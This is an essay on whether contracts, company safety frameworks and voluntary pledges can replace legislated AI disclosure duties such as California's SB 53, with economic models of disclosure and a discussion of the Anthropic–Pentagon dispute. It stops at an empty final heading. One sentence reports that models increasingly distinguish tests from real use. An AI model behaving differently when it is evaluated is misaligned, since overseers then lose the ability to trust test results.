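# Private contracts and internal governance as substitutes for legislated AI disclosure duties

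## Disclosure duties and the private channels that can take their place

A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to report specified facts about an AI system or its safety practices to the public or a regulator. Most such duties are recent and fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, but most of its obligations apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws that take effect in 2027, according to a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

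Companies were promising to test their models and report the results before any of these state laws existed. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety policy for their most advanced models in 2025, and judged that most risk management was still voluntary. Legal and private obligations now overlap in much of what they cover, which raises the question of whether the private ones could be enough on their own. This question matters most in the United States. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Trump administration has opposed state laws on frontier AI and wants Congress to override them with a light national framework.

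### Public reports and confidential filings

Some disclosure duties require only a confidential filing, which is a report that a company must give to a regulator but not to the public. A company can fully meet such a duty while the public learns nothing. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), contains both public and confidential duties. A large developer that releases a new model must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send its assessments of the risk from using models inside the company to California's Office of Emergency Services instead, and these are exempt from the state's public records law.

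The European Union relies more on filings with a regulator. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sends the European AI Office a report on each new high-risk model. METR notes that the company must publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

California's legislators found that making some of this information public could threaten public safety. That is easy to believe for tests on biological weapons, since a full account of what a model got right is partly a guide to what to ask it. But if the information stays secret, nobody outside the regulator's office can check the company's account or whether the regulator acted on it.

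### The private channels

A private channel is any way to create a safety obligation without legislation. It may be a contract, an internal policy or a negotiated commitment.

Contracts can add safety obligations or override them. A flow-down clause passes a buyer's legal or policy obligations on to its supplier. For instance, a bank that must document its software can use one to require its AI vendor to supply the documents. An any-lawful-use clause lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the vendor's own policy prohibits it.

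The most important internal policy is the safety framework, which sets out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its framework on what it calls if-then commitments, which require the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of capability. The example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

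A negotiated commitment is a pledge or agreement that companies and a government reach without legislation, often without penalties. Even one made at the White House counts as private here, because no legislature voted for it, a company that does not sign owes nothing, and the government takes part as a negotiator rather than a lawmaker. Governments have also distinguished these commitments from law. The companies that signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) intended their commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The one-page accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

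The label fits less well if a company does not feel free to refuse. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announces the nonprofit's lawsuit over a federal scheme for reviewing models before release. It calls the scheme "so-called voluntary" and argues that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products. If that is right, the obligation differs from a pledge because it has much of the force of law, though no legislature debated or enacted it.

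A private duty is a substitute if it takes the place of a legal one, and a complement if it depends on the legal one or strengthens it. The flow-down clause is usually a complement, because if the buyer's legal duty were repealed, there might be nothing left to pass on. Private duties can also shape the law, as company frameworks did when they served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's law and the EU's AI Act, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes. Whether a private duty can replace a legal one therefore depends on how much of the private duty would remain without the legal one.

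### One obligation in five forms

A disclosure duty could require developers to test whether a model helps users make biological weapons and to report the result. Some companies already run such tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon.

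A disclosure obligation can have almost the same wording in a statute, a contract or a pledge, but who has power over it changes. That power includes waiver, which is a decision that the obligation need not be met, either in one case or altogether.

| Form | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can waive it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with publication | Anyone can read the duty and the result, apart from redactions | The legislature | No official, case by case; SB 53 gives way to federal law and to conflicting federal contracts | The state Attorney General |
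| Confidential filing | Anyone can read the duty; only the regulator's staff see the result | The legislature; under SB 53 the developer may set a different timetable | As for the statute | The state Attorney General |
| Clause in a customer's contract | The two parties | The two parties together | The customer | The customer |
| Line in a safety framework | Anyone can read a published framework; the company decides who sees the result, unless a law requires publication | The company | The company's leadership, at the risk of a penalty where SB 53 applies | The company itself; the Attorney General where SB 53 applies |
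| Pledge to a government | Anyone, if the parties publish it; the result may stay with the company or the government | The company, or both sides by renegotiation | Either side, in practice | Usually nobody in law |

SB 53 comes closest to the statutory version. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level assistance in creating a biological weapon, so a large developer's published summary must address that risk. The company may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify any redaction, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

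The Act does not let any official excuse an individual developer from the duty to publish. However, it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The parties to such a contract can therefore override part of the public duty without California's approval.

In the confidential version, the same Attorney General enforces the same penalty, but the public does not see the summaries of internal risk. Only staff at the Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know may see them. The developer must file summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. If the office did not act on a late or thin filing, outsiders could not easily find out.

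A filing duty can also rest on an executive order, which is less secure than a statute because a president can revoke it without a vote in Congress. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounted.

A drug company buying access to a model might insist on a contract clause requiring the vendor to test each new version for help with biological weapons and share the result. This could be a demanding obligation, since the buyer may have scientists who can judge the test, and it can stop paying. But the buyer can also trade the clause for a discount at the next renewal, or never ask for the result, without telling anyone else. The people a released pathogen would harm are outside the contract, and under American law outsiders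 generally cannot sue on a contract unless the parties meant to give them that right. Contracts can also suppress disclosure, which is why SB 53 bars frontier developers from using them to stop safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

A company writes its own safety framework, is bound by it, and judges whether it has complied. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the framework's "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders make the final decision. Companies can also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after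 version 1.0.

Under SB 53, a large developer now faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework, and it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if it makes a material change. Under these rules, the same sentence about biological testing has legal weight at a company with $600 million in revenue but not at one with $400 million.

In 2023 the companies made a pledge worded almost exactly like the example. They told the White House that they would test major new models for dangers, including whether the models could lower barriers to developing biological weapons, and that they would publish reports that included their safety evaluations. Both promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies would publish findings on dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible.

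The pledge companies made at a summit in Seoul a year later is similar. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share a fuller version with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. Neither document provides for a penalty. Nor does the 2026 accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

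### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: the Biden White House announces the first voluntary commitments, a date recorded in Crowell & Moring's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023). Seven companies take part.
- 12 September 2023: eight more companies join, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
- 21 May 2024: the British government publishes the Seoul commitments, in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
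- August 2024: the US government's AI testing centre announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 comes into force.
- 5 May 2026: the testing centre announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
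- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report.
- 31 December 2026: the deadline for those companies to hire outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

### Three positions

The first view is that contracts and self-governance can replace legislated duties, because companies and their customers understand the systems and can revise obligations as fast as the models change. This view fits industry's preference for flexible frameworks, which CSIS attributes to companies wanting to keep decisions in line with their own products and business models.

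The opposing view is that these duties belong in public law, because voluntary reporting depends on the goodwill of those with the most to lose from it. California's legislators made a version of this argument in SB 53, finding that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The middle position is that each company should write its own safety policy and the law should require the company to publish and follow it. SB 53 mostly works this way, and an analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch".

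These camps disagree partly about legal design, including who can see an obligation, who can waive or rewrite it, and who can act when a company breaks it. The rest of their disagreement is factual, about whether companies keep their voluntary promises and whether private duties fill the gap when a government withdraws a legal one.

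## The case for contracts and self-governance

The case for contracts and self-governance starts from how little anyone knows about governing AI. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argues in *On Private Governance* (2025) that governments should generally avoid using policy to pursue goals they cannot define. Nobody can yet formally measure whether a model is safe or reliable, so a legislature that writes detailed rules today will probably get some wrong and then find them hard to change.

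Ball has a stake in the question. He helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and left for OpenAI to lead a team working on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his start date as 6 July 2026. He wrote the work discussed here before he started, the latest piece shortly before.

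### Rules that can change with the models

Ball thinks government is often slow for a good reason. A state can seize property and imprison people, so it should apply its rules consistently and give people time to learn them. A private standards body has no such powers, so it can experiment and revise its rules often without threatening anyone's liberty. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (80,000 Hours, 2025) quotes him making the related point that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

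His best example of a rule that aged badly is the training threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold. The o1 models improve when they get more computing power to work through a user's question, and a training threshold does not count that computing. Training computation is also hard to measure, because regulators would have to decide whether to include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or runs that failed and had to restart.

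SB 53 uses the same threshold, so the criticism applies to current law. But Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a better statute, one that would regulate companies instead of models and use a trigger such as annual spending on AI research. SB 53 already does this in part, since most of its obligations depend on revenue. The o1-mini example shows that one kind of legal threshold goes out of date quickly, but it doesn't show that legislation in general cannot keep up.

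A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it learns something, and Anthropic gave experience with earlier versions of its policy as one reason for rewriting it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees legislation as essential but slow, and self-governance as nimbler but less forceful. Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the board that Meta created to review its decisions about online content, think credible oversight needs standards that a company cannot change for day-to-day convenience.

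That requirement conflicts with the flexibility argument. A company that can correct a policy in a week can also weaken it just as quickly, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it has done.

### Knowledge that legislators lack

Developers know things about their models that regulators do not. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that the companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, not a regulator under White House control.

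Government also has practical handicaps, which Ball describes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and Congress may not fund the work even when both parties support it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has lacked the money to enforce export controls on AI chips properly and relies on outdated computer systems, even though the controls have often had bipartisan support. A private body could raise money from philanthropists and companies. Ball adds in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that it could also pay salaries well above government scales and buy computing power quickly.

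The argument about staff is weaker than the one about money. Ball concedes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes hired capable experts. But governments don't always keep the experts they hire. According to *What Should Be Done*, the Trump administration hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run its AI testing centre, and senior officials fired that person within days. This is a reason to put the work beyond any one administration's control, but an independent public agency might achieve that too.

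A second difficulty is lack of expertise. Ball argues that public officials who know less than the companies they regulate tend to defer to them. A private body would face the same gap in knowledge, and it might also depend on the companies for its income. To address this, Ball proposes that several private bodies compete, with the government authorising and overseeing them.

### Dealings that no statute describes

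Contracts can regulate details that a legislature would never consider. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a system that acts without a person approving each step. A company's security software may let its agent contact an approved supplier but fail to stop it from placing an order above its spending limit. A contract with the supplier can define what the agent has authority to buy and who bears the loss if it exceeds that authority.

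Blycha and colleagues think people calling for AI legislation underrate this kind of private law. They are promoting their own system for writing and enforcing such contracts, but even they describe contracts as depending on legislation. A promise to "comply with all applicable laws" means little until legislatures and courts have made such laws. Contracts also can't easily bind outsiders. If a company cancels its agent's authority and records this in a public register, legislation determines whether that counts as notice to people who never signed a contract with the company.

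Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the case for whole markets. Insurers can charge more for risky systems, auditors can check a vendor's claims, large buyers can set conditions, and investors can ask questions before they commit money. The paper expresses the incentive as a formula for the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

Suppose a buyer values an AI system at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the possible returns vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes risk. A bank that expects a return of 100, with a spread of 40 and a λ of 0.5, values the system at 80. If the vendor discloses test results that persuade the bank the spread is only 20, the value rises to 90. The vendor therefore gains from disclosing even if no law requires it.

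However, Tomei and colleagues argue that insurers, buyers and investors need standardised disclosures before they can price risk well, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. A statute is one obvious way to make companies produce these disclosures.

### Telling a few people more than the public

Companies may disclose more to a small audience they trust. Ball argues that they will withhold commercially sensitive information from a regulator that might use it against them, and that sharing it directly with competitors risks an antitrust investigation. A neutral private body could receive it instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

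*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes existing legal tools for limited disclosure. A non-disclosure agreement can let an auditor or researcher see confidential material without passing it on. A court can allow only one side's lawyers and experts to see evidence. Under phased disclosure, a company first discloses basic facts, such as where its data came from, and must reveal more if those facts suggest a problem.

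Cofone and Strandburg write about algorithms that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. One worry is that applicants will learn to game the system. For frontier models, the closest parallel is an attacker using a safety report to get past the safeguards, which is a stronger reason for secrecy. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* accepts that reason but distinguishes protecting technical details from protecting a company from embarrassment. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide what to withhold, and that the public version should still include the evaluator's conclusion and any material disagreement.

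None of this requires the company to choose the audience. SB 53, for example, already limits by statute who receives its confidential filings. Cofone and Strandburg call public disclosure the "gold standard" and want the law to mandate disclosure, because companies can use secrecy to hide poor choices. They also warn that auditors have their own interests, so it matters who pays them.

### The burden on speech

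American companies can also object that a disclosure duty compels them to speak. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, but it does not stop two companies from agreeing to share test results or one company from voluntarily publishing a policy.

The strength of the compelled-speech objection depends on what a law requires. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A duty to publish a test score looks more like the requirement in *Zauderer*, while a duty to explain how a company judges catastrophic risk is closer to the one in *X Corp.*, because the subject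 is contested and the answer is partly opinion. A suit against Colorado's AI law has also raised this objection.

### Where Ball ends up

Ball's own proposals keep a large role for law. In the 2025 *Framework*, the government authorises private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification is voluntary and protects a developer from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. *On Private Governance* also calls for "clear transparency rules" so that the public can hold the industry to account.

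By June 2026 Ball wanted Congress to turn the disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. *What Should Be Done* treats the companies' own safety frameworks as the best available starting point for standards and proposes that private auditors, perhaps licensed by the government, check that the companies follow them. Ball argues for auditors because outsiders cannot be sure that a company is following its framework, and because a static document reveals little about a company that is using unreleased models to build more powerful ones. He leaves open whether the government should require certification or only reward it.

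Ball accepts that these auditors would at first check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves. He argues that the leading developers are currently best placed to write good rules, that the rules will improve only with experience, and that there is little time. This is a reasonable defence of a starting point, but it does not guarantee that the rules will become stricter.

So the best-developed version of the private case relies on a legal disclosure duty. OpenAI, Ball's employer, does not defend fully replacing legal duties either. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. Anyone who wants to do without the legal duty has to explain why companies would disclose bad news when nothing compels them to.

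### Why a firm might disclose without a law

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what economists call the unravelling argument. If a seller can prove how good its product is, buyers will treat silence as a sign that the product is bad. Sellers with good products then disclose their quality to avoid being mistaken for bad ones, which makes buyers think even less of those who stay silent.

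In a simple example, five AI firms have safety quality of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each firm knows its own quality and can either prove it or stay silent. If a firm proves its quality, buyers pay what the firm is worth. They value a silent firm at the average of all the silent firms. At first, all five are silent.

| Firms still silent | Value of a silent firm | Who speaks if disclosure is free | Who speaks if disclosure costs 15 |
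|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 | 70 (nets 55) and 90 (nets 75) |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 (nets 35) |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 | Nobody (30 would net 15) |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody | Not reached |

When disclosure is free, every firm except the worst discloses its quality, and buyers can infer that the silent firm has the lowest quality. Buyers therefore learn every firm's quality without a law requiring disclosure.

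If disclosure costs 15, the process stops early. The firm at 30 would net only 15 by disclosing, but it gets 20 by staying silent alongside the firm at 10. Buyers can no longer tell the two apart, so they value the worst firm at twice its true quality. The least safe firms, which a disclosure duty most needs to reach, therefore stay silent.

Buyers' expectations also matter. If buyers already assumed that any silent firm was a 10, the firm at 30 would prefer to pay and net 15. A strong custom of disclosure could therefore partly substitute for a law, but the worst firm would still say nothing.

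### Do the assumptions hold for frontier AI?

The argument depends on claims that buyers can verify, but safety claims about frontier models are hard to verify. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The second *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access.

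Auditors could help, but the companies might choose and pay them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares such auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency would not give the top rating, a bank could go to another. The agencies had government certification, as Ball's auditors might. If the firm at 10 can buy a certificate for 70, buyers learn little from either silence or disclosure.

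The fees and staff time needed for disclosure matter more to small companies than to large ones. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. For a large developer, these expenses are probably small compared with the risk of giving away commercial secrets, creating evidence for a lawsuit or showing attackers where a model is weak. The example uses a disclosure cost of 15 for every firm, but these risks are likely to be greater for a firm with worse results to report, which would make the least safe firms even more likely to stay silent.

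Buyers also have to notice when a firm stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Large corporate customers may do so. Ball predicts in *What Should Be Done* that if a certification system existed, few large corporations would use models from uncertified developers, and those developers would struggle to find insurance. No such system exists yet. Tomei and colleagues warn that buyers can underestimate their own aversion to risk when they lack information or are swayed by hype. If buyers in the example kept valuing every silent firm at 50, the firms at 10 and 30 would never disclose, even if disclosure were free.

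Regulators could draw the conclusion instead. Cofone and Strandburg argue that it is a warning sign if a company cannot produce reasonable error rates for an important algorithm. But this works best when there is a settled expectation of what every company should report, which Cofone and Strandburg would create by law.

The assumption that fits frontier AI worst is that the harm falls on buyers. A bank that buys a coding assistant cares whether it writes faulty code. The bank has much less reason to pay for evidence that the same model will not help a stranger make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be its customers or shareholders. The expected return in Tomei and colleagues' formula is private, so it leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. Ball also accepts that developers have a lasting role in preventing major harm to third parties.

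In the example of the five firms, suppose buyers bear only a fifth of the harm, and so care about safety a fifth as much. They would now pay 18 for the safest firm's product if it proved its quality, and 10 for any firm's product while all five are silent. After paying 15 to disclose, the safest firm would keep only 3, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent, so neither it nor the other four disclose.

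## The case for keeping these duties in public law

Buyers who bear little of the harm from an unsafe model have little reason to insist on the safety reports their contracts promise. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, criticises "regulation by contract". Under this approach, deals between the government and individual companies, rather than statutes, set the rules for military AI. Sanchez-Graells, in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same phrase to the British government's approach to buying AI. David Gantt, a Harvard law student, adds a democratic objection in the essay *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (2026).

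Tillipman and Gantt were responding to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Their examples therefore limit what a customer may do rather than require a developer to report. Most of their argument also applies to reporting duties, because it is about who controls a promise.

### Who controls a contract

A contract binds only those who sign it. A buyer who dislikes one developer's terms can go to another, so a strict contract sets no minimum standard for the industry. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the government retaliated, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that at least one other company, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the military wanted. SB 53, by contrast, applies to every developer above its thresholds, whatever their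 customers prefer.

A contract can also fail to bind the company that provides the AI. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal civilian agencies, drafted a clause that would make contractors responsible for the providers whose AI their products use. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, gives the example of a company selling a document tool built on Anthropic's Claude. That company would have to ensure that Anthropic complied, though it might have no practical way to check.

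Parties usually negotiate contracts in private. OpenAI published some of its Pentagon terms but not the full agreement, and did not say what type of contract it had signed. Tillipman argues that without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the limits are enforceable. Secrecy can also extend to other parts of the same government. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* describes a city where council members did not know about a technology partnership because the city did not treat philanthropic gifts like ordinary purchases.

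Gantt's main objection would remain even if every contract were public. He agrees with Anthropic's limits but thinks elected representatives should set them, not a company's leaders. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) makes a similar point by comparison with nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research, which all have binding international rules. Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, instead sees the dispute over the limits as an ordinary disagreement between a seller and a buyer. Both views can be right, because a company's freedom to choose what it sells does not settle what the military should be allowed to do.

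Public opinion leans towards Gantt's view. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found that people on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority. However, Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa had no significant preference. These results are evidence about the legitimacy of each arrangement, but they do not show which makes AI safer.

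The parties to a contract can also rewrite it whenever they agree. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs within days. Tillipman notes that public backlash, not a formal legal review, prompted the change. The amendment added a restriction on surveillance, but the parties could remove it just as quickly. Gantt worries that a new chief executive or board at Anthropic could quietly revise its terms, and that shareholders will dislike limits that cost the company money.

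Statutes are not permanent either, as the suspension of Colorado's AI law shows. But a legislature has to vote to repeal a duty, which gives opponents notice and a chance to object.

Finally, a contract usually gives outsiders no remedy, and even the parties may get one too late. Under most federal contracts, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Some Pentagon agreements fall outside that system and give the company only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to terminate the agreement, but only after the government has used the model in the disputed way. Gantt also doubts that Anthropic could detect misuse on classified systems, or that a court would stop a president's military operation.

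This part of the argument applies less well to disclosure duties in ordinary business, where a buyer can stop paying until a promised report arrives. A statute also does not always give outsiders a remedy. Under SB 53, members of the public depend on the Attorney General to act, but they can at least see whether a company has published its report and complain to an elected official if it has not.

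### A waiver that benefits both parties

Suppose a contract requires a developer to test each new version of a model and give the buyer the results. Skipping one test saves the developer 8. The buyer loses 3 because it knows less about the product, and outsiders bear 20 in expected harm. The buyer would not give up the test for nothing, but the developer can offer a discount of 5.

| | Effect of skipping the test | Side payment | Net result |
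|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +8 | −5 | +3 |
| Buyer | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Outsiders | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Society | −15 | 0 | −15 |

Both parties are better off, and society loses 15. Any payment between 3 and 8 would have the same effect on the total.

More generally, let C be the developer's saving, B the buyer's loss and H the harm to outsiders. The parties gain from a waiver if C > B, but society gains only if C > B + H. With the numbers above, the parties would skip any test that costs more than 3, while society benefits only from skipping tests that cost more than 23. The parties would therefore drop every test that costs between 3 and 23, even though society should keep them. The gap between the two thresholds equals the harm to outsiders, so contracts are least reliable for the most dangerous models.

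In principle, the outsiders could pay to keep the test, since they stand to lose 20 and the two parties together gain only 5 from skipping it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could solve such problems by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. But the possible victims of a released pathogen don't know who they are, cannot easily organise, and have probably never heard of the clause. A law that made the buyer pay for harm to outsiders would also solve the problem, by raising the buyer's loss to 23, but this would again rely on public law.

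Sometimes one party can avoid a duty without asking the other. GSA's revised clause, published in June 2026, restricts what vendors may do with data about the government's use of AI. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, points out that the vendor decides first whether a record falls under the restriction. The vendor does not have to document this decision or which records it excluded. The government can request existing documents, but it is unlikely to ask about a decision it doesn't know the vendor made.

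### What changes when an official must waive the duty openly

Now suppose a statute requires the same test for the public's benefit. An official may waive it, but must publish the decision and the reasons. The developer can no longer buy a waiver with a payment of 5, because that would be a bribe. The official is also supposed to count the harm to outsiders, and so compares a saving of 8 with a total loss of 23.

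This works even if the official is not especially conscientious. If the official gives harm to outsiders a weight of w, where 1 means full weight, the waiver looks worthwhile only if 8 > 3 + 20w, which requires w to be below 0.25. An official who cares about outsiders at least a third as much as about the two companies will refuse.

Publication gives outsiders a chance to object before the harm occurs and lets voters judge the decision later. It also allows sensible exceptions. If a test cost the developer 30, skipping it would benefit society by 7, and the official could give that as the reason for an exception.

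This can still fail. The developer keeps the whole saving of 8, while the loss of 20 may be spread across millions of people, so the developer has more reason to lobby than any one of them. The official may also have divided loyalties. A government contracting officer, for example, is a public official but represents the buyer. Under GSA's revised clause, that officer can authorise additional uses of government data in writing, but this does not inform the public.

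An official can also choose not to enforce a duty, or lack the money to enforce it, as with the export controls on AI chips. Nobody has to publish a decision not to sue. A duty to publish a report by a fixed date reduces this problem because anyone can notice when the report is missing, whereas the public can't tell whether a company has made a confidential filing.

Government control without a transparent legal process has some of the same faults as a private contract. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to two of its models, and lifted the order 18 days later, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted that response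 when it criticised AI policy made in private.

### Do private limits reduce the pressure for legislation?

Gantt also claims that private limits make legislation less likely. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect with no protest, hearing or vote, and people who might have demanded a law would have had less reason to. If he is right, a private limit can do harm even when the company keeps its promise.

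Gantt's historical example is the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate investigation that exposed domestic surveillance by the CIA and FBI. Congress then passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. The example shows that exposure can lead to legislation, but not that a private limit would have prevented it. Gantt also cites the Act's 2008 amendments, which fit his argument poorly because they authorised warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad.

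Better evidence would come from comparing support for a law among similar people, only some of whom had heard about a private limit. Examples of legislators who dropped a bill and gave a company's promise as the reason would also help.

The closest evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

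By contrast, two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, on practices such as selling cage-free eggs, suggest that a company's announcement can increase support for legislation, depending on people's politics. When a company adopts a practice, some people may conclude that it has dealt with the problem, while others may become convinced that the problem is real. The paper notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private governance changes what voters want.

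Neither set of experiments was about AI, but if Malhotra and colleagues' result carries over, Anthropic's limits were unlikely to displace much legislation, because a major competitor quickly accepted different terms. A pledge by the whole industry would be a greater concern. It could also give an illusion of significant action, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) warns is a risk of public commitments.

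The Pentagon dispute offers a partial test. Less than three weeks after the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to ban the military from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026) quotes her as saying Congress was "behind". In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the text would also create a repository for AI failures and near misses, but that its protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

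This sequence fits Gantt's view that conflict over a private limit attracts attention, but it does not show what would have happened if the Pentagon had quietly agreed. Liang attributes the interest in Congress to wider unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, so even the link to Anthropic's dispute is uncertain. The bills also overlapped heavily with the company's limits, which suggests that legislators can copy private limits.

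Voluntary promises do not appear to have ended political interest in AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though the question was too broad to measure support for disclosure duties.

### What to do until a law passes

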